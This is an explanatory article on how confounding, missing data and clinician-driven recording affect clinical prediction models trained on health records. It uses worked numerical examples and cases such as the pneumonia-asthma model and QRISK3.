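# Reliability of clinical AI models under confounding and missing data

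## What does a clinical prediction model learn from health records?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning system that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome, such as death in hospital or a heart attack within ten years, from recorded features such as age, blood pressure, diagnoses and test results. Many models learn from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital records of visits, tests, diagnoses, drugs and notes that hospitals and clinics keep for care and billing. These records were not designed as a research sample. They contain what clinicians chose to measure, write down and treat, and can omit factors that affect what happens to the patient.

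The models take several forms. Risk scores, such as the QRISK3 calculator for cardiovascular disease in British primary care, combine a set of predictors into one probability. Image classifiers take a scan, such as one of an infant's kidneys, and return the probability of a finding. Treatment recommenders pick an option for the patient, and *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) classes this task as causal from the outset. The newest models train on whole records. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the record vendor Epic that predicts the next event in a patient's chart and estimates risks by simulating many possible continuations. Its training data come from a pool of more than 300 million patients and, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), 16.3 billion encounters.

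### From the bedside to the training file

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, a clinician may examine him, suspect a heart attack and order a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The order enters the record, then the result, then the drugs the clinician gives in response. The patient's condition changes, partly because of the drugs, and later entries reflect the change. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a cycle in which physiology shapes the clinician's beliefs, beliefs shape actions, and actions alter physiology. The paper lists one heart-attack patient's first-day charges, which include an ECG, an echocardiogram, two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. A reader can guess the diagnosis from that list without seeing any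 test results.

Clinician-initiated data are entries that exist because a clinician decided to act, such as an order for a non-routine test. They exclude the laboratory result, which reflects the patient's body.

The timing and number of entries also depend on clinicians' decisions. Hospitals draw routine blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, but a patient who deteriorates at 2 a.m. is tested then. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour swing in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the swing to more intensive sampling of sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the quantity of data in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services.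 Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' physical-status scale, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A researcher who keeps only patients with "enough" data therefore ends up with a sicker sample.

Money also influences what gets recorded. *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* lists billing and performance targets as the most common purposes of documentation besides care itself. *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data* warns that records kept for such purposes may lack accurate detail on the patient's condition and may omit factors that influenced treatment. Clinicians also know things they never enter, such as what nurses and doctors learn from talking to the patient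 (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and recommendations for electronic health records data extraction and preparation*).

Albu and colleagues then describe two more stages. Engineers extract the data from the hospital's databases into tables, and researchers prepare those tables for modelling. Each stage can make the file a less accurate record of the patient. One common error is the temporal leak, in which the model trains on information that nobody had at the moment of prediction. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 6 a.m. and the laboratory reports the result at 9 a.m. If the file dates the result to 6 a.m., a model predicting at 7 a.m. gets a value that did not yet exist. Nagarathnam and colleagues guard against this by placing a marker at the time of collection and the value at the time of the result. When a hospital starts using a model, its software has to repeat the extraction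 and preparation steps on live data, or the model will receive inputs unlike the ones it trained on.

### What the training aims at

The developer chooses a moment of prediction, collects the predictors known by then (x₁ to xₖ) and attaches the outcome that followed. In logistic regression, the standard method for a yes-or-no outcome, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the patient's risk. The software picks the coefficients b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A neural network replaces the sum with a much more flexible function, but the target is the same: the share of patients with these recorded features who went on to have the outcome, given the care they received at the time. This is the risk under current care, which can differ from the risk under a treatment that someone is now considering. Nothing in the fitting procedure separates a cause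 of the outcome from a feature that merely accompanies it.

A model with many parameters and few patients can also fit the noise in its training data, a problem called overfitting. Its accuracy on those patients then overstates how well it will perform on new ones. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe the usual remedies in *Developing clinical prediction models*. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into, for example, ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. In bootstrapping, which they prefer, the developer refits the model on many random resamples of the patients and measures how much accuracy drops when each refitted model is tested on the original data. Both methods are forms of internal validation, which estimates performance on new patients from the same population. External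 validation tests the model on data from outside the training set, ideally from a different place or period.

### How to measure accuracy

The following invented table shows 1,000 patients whom a model has sorted into three levels of risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Had the outcome | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

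Suppose the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. That makes 300 flagged patients, of whom 90 have the outcome.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 90 of 125, or 72%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged: 665 of 875, or 76%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 90 of 300, or 30%.

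PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 25 patients in 1,000 have the outcome, the model flags 18 of them along with 234 patients who don't have it, and PPV falls to 7%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 125 × 875 = 109,375 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk in 67,850 pairs, and both patients have the same predicted risk in 32,175. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.77.

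Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. The predictions in the table are perfectly calibrated, since the outcome occurs in 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 20% of those at 20%, and 50% of those at 50%. Halving every prediction, to 2.5%, 10% and 25%, does not change the ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.77. But twice as many patients then have the outcome as the model predicts, and only 100 patients reach the 20% threshold, which cuts sensitivity from 72% to 40%.

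Statisticians summarise calibration with two numbers from the equation

log-odds of observed risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk

where the log-odds of p is log(p / (1 − p)). The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1. Zero is ideal, and a positive value means that the predictions are too low on average (for the halved predictions it is about 0.85). The calibration slope is the value of b when both numbers are free. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If 8% of the patients with a predicted risk of 5% have the outcome, and 35% of those with a predicted risk of 50%, the slope across those two groups is 0.62.

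Real models can also rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours, giving a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64% and a PPV of 72%. It ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its risk estimates were too low across nearly the whole range. There were 23% more cancers than it predicted, with a calibration intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93.

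### A causal diagram with three variables

Performance measures cannot show whether a predictor causes the outcome or is only associated with it. Epidemiologists use causal diagrams, also known as directed acyclic graphs, to make that distinction. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) defines them as diagrams in which each variable is a node, each arrow stands for an assumed causal effect, and no variable can cause itself.

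```
             earlier hypertension (C)
               |                  |
               v                  v
blood-pressure drug (A)  --->  cardiovascular disease (Y)
```

Earlier hypertension (C) is a confounder in this diagram, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. It leads doctors to prescribe the drug (A) and raises the risk of disease (Y). Drug and disease would therefore be correlated in the data even if the drug had no effect. The route from A through C to Y is a backdoor path, and an analyst closes it by comparing patients with the same value of C.

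Adjusting for a confounder requires a record of it. The PREDICT model, fitted to primary care data from over 400,000 people in New Zealand, has no predictor for earlier episodes of hypertension. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) enter the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, and the model predicts a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11%. When the medication entry is changed to "no", the predicted risk drops to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues think confounding is the most likely explanation, and the lower prediction is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication.

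Earlier hypertension is an unmeasured confounder here, which means a confounder that is missing from the data or not used in the analysis. "Hidden variable" is a broader term for any unrecorded factor that affects the data. An inherited trait that raises cardiovascular risk, but that no doctor knows about when prescribing, is a hidden variable but not a confounder, because it has an arrow to Y and none to A. It makes the predictions less precise but does not create a false link between drug and disease.

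A missing value is a different kind of gap, in which the record has a field for earlier hypertension but the field is empty for this patient. The diagram then needs a fourth node, "C recorded or not", with arrows from whatever determines whether someone fills in the field. Often that is a clinician's decision to order a test, which is why *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms* considers such values likely to be missing not at random, meaning that the gap depends on what nobody recorded.

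Mediators and colliders on the diagram also matter for prediction. A mediator lies between treatment and outcome, as blood pressure does if the drug works by lowering it. A collider is caused by two other variables, and selecting patients by its value can make those variables look related when they are not.

Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* that a diagram has to include common causes that the data don't record. Only 37% of the 144 published diagrams that Tennant and colleagues examined included an unobserved variable, and no article reported checking its diagram against its data. Such a check can contradict some of the arrows in a diagram, but it generally can't rule out an unrecorded common cause.

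### Three claims that run together

Three claims about a clinical prediction model each need their own evidence: that it is accurate on past patients at this hospital, that it will be accurate on other or future patients, and that acting on its predictions will help patients. Readers can easily take a high reported AUROC to mean all three. Hidden variables can undermine each claim in a different way.

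Internal validation supports the claim that a model is accurate on past patients. An unmeasured confounder does little to weaken that claim. PREDICT, for example, could give correct risks both for women who take the medication and for women who do not, and still be useless as advice on whether to take it. The danger is an unrecorded process that determines which patients' outcomes are recorded. Joshi and colleagues describe models that detect structural heart disease from an ECG. Only an echocardiogram can confirm the disease, so the developers have true labels only for patients whom a clinician sent for one. The test set has the same gap as the training set, so cross-validation within these data cannot show how the model performs on everyone else with an ECG. The disease will have a different prevalence in that wider group, so the model's positive predictive value will also differ.

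A model loses accuracy on other or future patients when the relation between a hidden variable and the recorded features changes. A new hospital may order tests for different reasons, so different values are missing, for different reasons (missingness shift). Or the model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicted the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Joshi and colleagues cite a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its performance deteriorated in a silent trial, in which a model runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format all differed from the training data. Large models also need local testing. Curiosity-0826-4B predicts death with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.94, depending on the setting, but Nagarathnam and colleagues still list local calibration and performance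 in new settings among the things to validate.

The unmeasured confounder undermines the claim that acting on the model will help patients, because that claim depends on what treatment would change. Van Calster and colleagues state that good discrimination and calibration do not justify using a model for decisions. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* makes the same point about AUROC in intensive care. Even when the treatment effect is known, several steps separate a prediction from a benefit. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*: the recommendation has to enter the clinician's decision, the clinician may follow or modify it, the ward may or may not carry out the decision, and only the treatment the patient receives can affect the outcome.

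They add that the overall adherence rate does not determine how many outcomes treatment prevents, and the table of 1,000 patients shows why. Suppose each alert recommends a new treatment that prevents one outcome in five, and clinicians override 90 of the 300 alerts. If all the overrides fall in the 20% group, the treated patients include 72 who would otherwise have the outcome, and treatment prevents it in about 14 of them. If all the overrides fall in the 50% group, the treated patients include only 45 who would otherwise have the outcome, and treatment prevents it in 9. The model, its AUROC and the 70% adherence rate are the same in both cases.

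## When does an unmeasured confounder make a prediction misleading?

A patient's "risk" can mean a forecast under current care, which statisticians write as P(Y | X) for recorded features X and outcome Y. It can also mean the share of patients with these features who would have the outcome if all of them received treatment A, or if none of them did. Statisticians write this second risk as P(Y | do(A), X), where "do" means that someone sets the treatment for everybody instead of observing who gets it. An unmeasured confounder can make an estimate of the second risk badly wrong even when the forecast is correct.

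### One thousand patients with the same record

Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in the record, but 500 are severely ill and 500 are mildly ill. Clinicians can see the difference at the bedside, but nobody writes it down. Without treatment, 40% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones die. Treatment halves both risks. Clinicians treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
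|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 85 (17%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Treating all 1,000 patients would lead to 125 deaths (12.5%), and treating none would lead to 250 (25%). But the record contains only the bottom row, where 17% of treated patients die compared with 16% of untreated patients, so the treatment looks useless or slightly harmful.

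The recorded figures are accurate as forecasts. A model that ignores treatment predicts a risk of 16.5% for every patient, which matches the 165 deaths among 1,000 patients. A model that includes treatment correctly predicts 17% for the patients these clinicians choose to treat and 16% for those they leave untreated. Both models would be perfectly calibrated on new patients at the same hospital. The 16% is misleading when someone takes it as the risk that a treated patient would face without treatment.

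Writing u for severity, the two quantities are

P(Y | A = a, X) = Σᵤ P(Y | a, X, u) × P(u | a, X)

P(Y | do(A = a), X) = Σᵤ P(Y | a, X, u) × P(u | X)

For treated patients, the upper formula gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, and the lower one gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. Both formulas use the same risks, but the upper one weights them by the mix of severity among patients who got the treatment, and the lower one by the mix among all patients. The results agree if severity doesn't influence who gets treated, or doesn't influence the outcome once treatment and X are fixed. A confounder has both influences, and the gap grows with their strength. Epidemiologists have formal measures of that strength. When the reason for prescribing is itself a risk factor, as severity is here, they call the problem confounding by indication.

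The forecast's own weakness is that it depends on how clinicians choose whom to treat. If they still treated 500 of the 1,000 patients but picked them without regard to severity, deaths would rise from 165 to about 188, even though the patients' records and the number of treatments would be the same.

### Three causal blind spots

In the 2025 journal version of their article, van Geloven and colleagues sort the misreadings by how the developer handled treatment in the training data. Some developers include it as a predictor, some restrict the data to only treated or only untreated patients, and some ignore it.

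The PREDICT model includes treatment as a predictor but has no input for earlier hypertension. For the 75-year-old woman in the journal version, it predicts a risk of 15% on blood-pressure medication and 11% off it. This is the same pattern as in the 1,000 patients, but stronger.

Two other mechanisms, selection and mediation, can produce equally strange advice from a model of this kind. Selection affected several models of patients with heart disease, which associated obesity with lower mortality. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so a slim patient with the disease is more likely to have some other cause, perhaps genetic, that may be more dangerous. Gaining weight would not remove that cause. Mediation may have affected a model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, which estimated a lower hazard of death from COVID-19 for smokers than for non-smokers. The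 model adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and so may have hidden part of the harm. Its developers warned against interpreting the result causally, but policymakers initially did so, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

Restricting the data to one treatment group does not solve the problem, because the model then describes patients whom doctors had already selected. In the 1,000-patient example, a model built on the 500 treated patients gives a risk of 17%, but the risk if everyone received the treatment is 12.5%. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 observational studies that built models for outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 gave decisions about starting it as their primary aim. EuroSCORE,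 which predicts death after heart surgery, has the same limitation when a surgeon uses it to decide whether to operate, since everyone in its development data had the operation. Excluding patients who start treatment later adds a further bias, because it selects patients by something that happened after the moment of prediction.

QRISK3 illustrates the third approach. British GPs use its estimate of ten-year cardiovascular risk to decide whether to offer a statin, so ideally they would know the patient's risk without one. The developers ignored statins that patients started during follow-up. A person's score may therefore be low partly because similar people went on to take statins. A high score is also hard to act on because it doesn't estimate the risk under more aggressive treatment. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) point out more generally in *From algorithms to action* that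 an outcome model relies on a fixed treatment policy. A rule such as "give chemotherapy only if the predicted risk of recurrence is high" changes that policy, so a model that passed validation under the old policy can still harm patients under the new one.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example of the third blind spot comes from the Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where most would be more comfortable and care cost a small fraction of a hospital stay. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other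 4,352. When each model labelled about 30% of the test patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died.

All 14,199 patients had been inpatients, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they stated explicitly, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, made the same assumption for a program that produced if-then rules from these data. They acknowledged that any such model had really learned to predict inpatient mortality. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients in the low-risk group to die. At one setting that met this target, the rules put 1,521 of the test patients in that group, and 15 of them died.

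*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule, learned from patient data, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. According to the paper, these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that asthmatics often seek care sooner. His abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, notes that the lower risk holds only if doctors treat these patients quickly and aggressively. The plan was to treat low-risk patients as outpatients, which would have taken away the care that made asthmatics low-risk.

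The explanation is very plausible, but it is based more on clinical knowledge than on measurement. Caruana and colleagues do not report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or what happened to those who did not. Van Geloven and colleagues call the explanation only the likely reason.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the inpatient data they led by about 0.02. The team still judged them too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They knew ways to correct the asthma error in a neural network too, but they worried about errors they had not found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment,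 a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk without anyone noticing.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model in which each feature, and a few pairs of features, adds its own visible curve to the risk score. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, which researchers on the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received early or aggressive care, and suggested deleting or redrawing the curves if further investigation confirmed this.

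Such editing removes a dangerous recommendation, but it does not estimate the risk an asthmatic patient would face at home. Whoever redraws the curve would have to supply that number from judgement. Clinicians inspecting the curves are also most likely to catch effects that look absurd. They would probably miss an effect with a believable sign but the wrong size, such as an age curve that is too flat because doctors treat old people more intensively. And when the developer deletes a feature and refits the model, its influence can shift to related features. Caruana and colleagues themselves warn against reading the curves causally.

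The database recorded asthma but not the care that came with it, and none of the patients had been treated at home instead of in hospital. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) also used these inpatients to derive a five-class risk rule in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, at a time of wide variation in how often doctors hospitalised such patients.

A later dataset did include outpatients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) trained models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. A "dire outcome" meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. At the chosen threshold, the best neural network selected 394 patients for home treatment, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome.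 Doctors had actually treated 280 patients at home, of whom five (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network appeared to be as safe as the doctors with far fewer admissions, and the paper estimated that this could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States.

However, 132 of the 394 patients had received hospital care, and the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to the very low risk threshold and the many patient features in the network. Of the 262 selected patients whom doctors had also treated at home, two (0.8%) had a dire outcome, compared with three of the 132 (2.3%) treated in hospital. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if doctors admitted patients who looked sicker than their records suggested. If home treatment had doubled the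 risk for those 132, the network's figure would have been 8 in 394 (2.0%), and its apparent advantage over the doctors would have disappeared.

### Prediction under interventions

The alternative is prediction under interventions, which directly estimates a patient's risk if they were to receive a stated treatment or go without it. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) lists the causal assumptions this requires. Below, Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment a, and L is the set of recorded confounders that are not among the predictors X.

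- Exchangeability: Y(a) is independent of A, given X and L. Among patients with the same X and L, those who got the treatment and those who did not would have fared alike under the same treatment.
- Positivity: 0 < P(A = a | X, L) < 1. Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.
- Consistency: Y = Y(a) for every patient who received a. The treatment in the data must be the one that the doctor is now considering.

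For a treatment that lasts for years, these conditions have to hold at every visit, because a blood-pressure reading in March can influence a prescription in April.

An analyst can look for failures of positivity by counting patients. The inpatient pneumonia database fails because nobody in it stayed at home, and no statistical adjustment can make up for that. Consistency depends largely on defining the treatment carefully. Exchangeability is the condition that an unmeasured confounder breaks, and the data cannot confirm that it holds. In the 1,000-patient example, 85 of the 500 treated patients and 80 of the 500 untreated patients died. A useless treatment that doctors gave at random could easily produce the same numbers.

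Developers can adjust for a confounder without making it a predictor in the model. Van Geloven and colleagues advise them to choose confounders and predictors separately. If a research team has recorded severity for its development patients, it can build a model that gives correct what-if risks without clinicians having to enter severity at the bedside.

One way to do this is inverse probability weighting, which counts each patient as 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they got, given their X and L. In the example, a severe treated patient has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a mild treated patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The 400 severe and 100 mild treated patients then stand for 500 of each, which is the mix in the whole group. Their weighted deaths are 80 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%. For the untreated, the calculation gives 40 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 250 in 1,000, or 25%. If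 nobody recorded severity, every patient has a weight of 2, and the estimated death rates are again 17% for the treated and 16% for the untreated.

A model can also take the treatment effect from outside the data, for instance from randomised trials. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with records of 4 million people in British primary care. One example patient, Jane, is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model estimates her ten-year cardiovascular risk at 17.68% with blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% without, wrongly implying that the drugs raise her risk. Yet that model is very well calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.1 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. When the drug effect is fixed at a published causal estimate, Jane's estimated risk is 12.79%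 with the drugs and 17.25% without.

A model still needs exchangeability even when its treatment effect is trustworthy, and Sperrin and colleagues list the absence of unmeasured confounding among their requirements. In the example of the 1,000 patients, suppose a trial has established that the treatment halves the risk, and the developer fixes that ratio and fits only the untreated risk, r. The predictions add up to the 165 recorded deaths when 500r + 500 × r/2 = 165, so r is 22%, and the risk with treatment is 11%. The true risks are 25% and 12.5%. The model now has the right ratio but underestimates both risks, because it assumes that treated and untreated patients were equally ill to begin with. The imported effect must also suit the new population and come from an analysis with the same predictors, because odds ratios and hazard ratios can change when an analyst adds predictors, even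 without confounding.

Repeat visits cause a different problem. If Jane starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the fixed-effect model's estimate of her risk on treatment falls from 12.79% to 11.05%. This counts the benefit twice, once through the treatment term and once through the lower pressure. Sperrin and colleagues therefore use the last reading from before treatment, which keeps her estimates at 13.01% and 17.54% on both visits. This assumes that her pressure would not have changed on its own. Many records also lack that reading, so the researchers had to impute it for 44% of men and 24% of women. Diet and exercise rarely appear in the records, so the researchers model their effect through blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, assuming that a given fall in pressure brings the same benefit however the patient achieves it.

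### Testing a what-if prediction

Models that predict outcomes under interventions are harder to evaluate than ordinary models because each patient's outcome is observed under only one treatment. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review in which none of 13 studies of such models had assessed performance. Testing the "no treatment" predictions only on untreated patients can be misleading. In the example, a correct model predicts a 25% risk of death without treatment for every patient, but only 16% of the untreated patients died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.64, so the model appears to overestimate the risk substantially.

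Keogh and van Geloven propose a procedure in two steps. The analyst first ends each patient's follow-up at the moment he departs from the treatment strategy in question, which they call artificial censoring. The remaining patients then receive weights equal to the inverse of their probability of having stuck to the strategy so far:

weight at time t = Π 1 / P(Aₛ = aₛ | earlier treatment, confounders up to s)

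with the product running over all visits s up to t. The weighted patients stand in for a population in which everyone followed the strategy, and the analyst computes calibration, a ranking measure similar to AUROC, and the average squared error of the predictions on them. With severity on record, the weighted death rate among the untreated in the example is 25%, and the correct model passes.

If severity is not recorded, the weighted rate is 16%, so the correct model fails the test and a confounded model that predicts 16% gets a perfect score. The evaluation relies on the same exchangeability assumption as the model, so a good result cannot show that the assumption holds.

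Sperrin and colleagues also use the imported treatment effect in their test. They estimate how long each patient would have remained free of disease under the other treatment, then compare the predictions with those adjusted times. In the 1,000-patient example, the equivalent step is to double the 85 deaths among the treated, which gives 170 + 80 = 250 deaths without treatment. That is 25%, so the test would show that the 22% above is too low. However, the method assumes that the size of the effect is correct, so an error in it would affect both the model and the test. Sperrin and colleagues suggest repeating the test with effects 10% or 20% larger and smaller, and comparing the result with that of Keogh and van Geloven's method where enough patients kept to one strategy.

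Randomised trials avoid most of this confounding because chance decides who gets the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe them as the only setting in which ordinary prediction methods may give valid what-if risks. But trials are often small and exclude many patients. When participants stop taking the drug, the analyst also needs causal methods to estimate the risk under continued treatment.

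### When risk under current care is enough

Many uses of a risk model involve no choice of treatment, and an unmeasured confounder does not make the prediction misleading for those uses. A manager planning beds and staff for 1,000 patients like those in the example needs to know that about 165 will die under the care they are going to get. The what-if figures of 125 and 250 would mislead her. Similarly, the pneumonia database was collected by a company mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after allowing for how ill their patients were. The low risk of asthmatic patients is the right number for that comparison, because it is what hospitals normally achieve with them.

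Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict 30-day readmission. Having around 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year lowers a patient's predicted risk, and they explain that many of these patients are on dialysis and already receive regular care. A hospital can use the model to forecast how many patients will return, but it would be a mistake to book extra visits for everyone else because of this association.

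Some treatment decisions can also be made without comparing a patient's risk with and without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that if the risk without treatment is low, the treatment may be unnecessary whatever its effect, and if the prognosis is poor even with treatment, doctors may decide against it. One risk estimate is enough in those cases, but it has to be a what-if risk. The risk under current care can reasonably replace the untreated risk only where few similar patients received the treatment or it made little difference to them.

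A model can also be useful for decisions without giving valid what-if risks. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that randomising pneumonia patients to home or hospital would be unethical, and suggested randomising clinicians to work with or without the decision aid instead. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians who could see a mortality model's predictions used fewer hospital resources, with no adverse effect on patients' well-being. The trial tested the model together with doctors who could overrule it, for example by admitting a patient they knew had asthma. It is good evidence for using that model in that way, but it doesn't show that a patient with a low predicted risk would be safe at home if no doctor reviewed the prediction.

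## Do models detect illness or the clinician's suspicion of it?

In the pneumonia trial, doctors could overrule the model after it made a prediction. Clinicians also influence predictions beforehand, since many of a model's inputs exist only because a clinician already suspected illness. A model can therefore look accurate mainly by repeating that suspicion.

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn et al., 2026) describes four patients, two of whom had the test, with results of 4.2 and 1.1. The other two have no result, but the software needs a number in the lactate column, so the analyst enters −1. The column now records the doctor's decision about whether to test as well as the result,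 since −1 means that nobody ordered the test.

The timing of orders and first treatments also carries information about what clinicians suspect. If a patient started antibiotics at noon, a doctor probably suspected an infection by then. Written notes can be more explicit. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) warns that progress notes may mention discharge plans before the formal discharge, so a model that reads them can appear to predict a decision the team has already made.

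A lactate order is already in the record when the model runs, so a timestamp check finds nothing wrong. In a temporal leak, by contrast, the model trains on information that nobody had yet. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the problem arises when people expect the same accuracy before any clinician has acted, or in a hospital where clinicians act differently.

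### How much do orders reveal?

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals had treated in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, it used simple models to predict whether a patient would be alive three years later. Whether a doctor had ordered the test, regardless of the result, was associated with survival for 233 tests (86%). For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors typically order at check-ups, they were less likely to die.

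They then compared how well each test's result and the timing of its order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. In 118 of these (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

Among patients who had a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors usually order blood tests at 4 a.m. only for patients they are worried about. The difference between inpatients and outpatients explained only part of the pattern.

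Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time, so the 68% doesn't apply to a model with hundreds of inputs. The test results weren't redundant either, since for 127 of the 174 tests, result and circumstances together predicted survival better than either did alone.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform using clinicians' actions but no measurements. They trained neural networks on demographic details, the circumstances of admission and charges from the first calendar day for 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The charges showed which tests and drugs a patient got, but the data contained no test results, vital signs or notes. Because the first day ended at midnight, a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed half an hour of charges. The researchers compared the networks with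 a published model that used full records from the first 24 hours.

| Outcome | AUROC, billing data | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

For deaths, the full-record model made less than half as many ranking errors as the charge-based model. An AUROC of 0.95 means that a model puts about 5 in 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, and 0.89 means about 11. However, the two models used different patients, and some of the charges were for routine care. The result shows that clinicians' actions are enough for a good forecast, but not that the full-record model got its accuracy from them.

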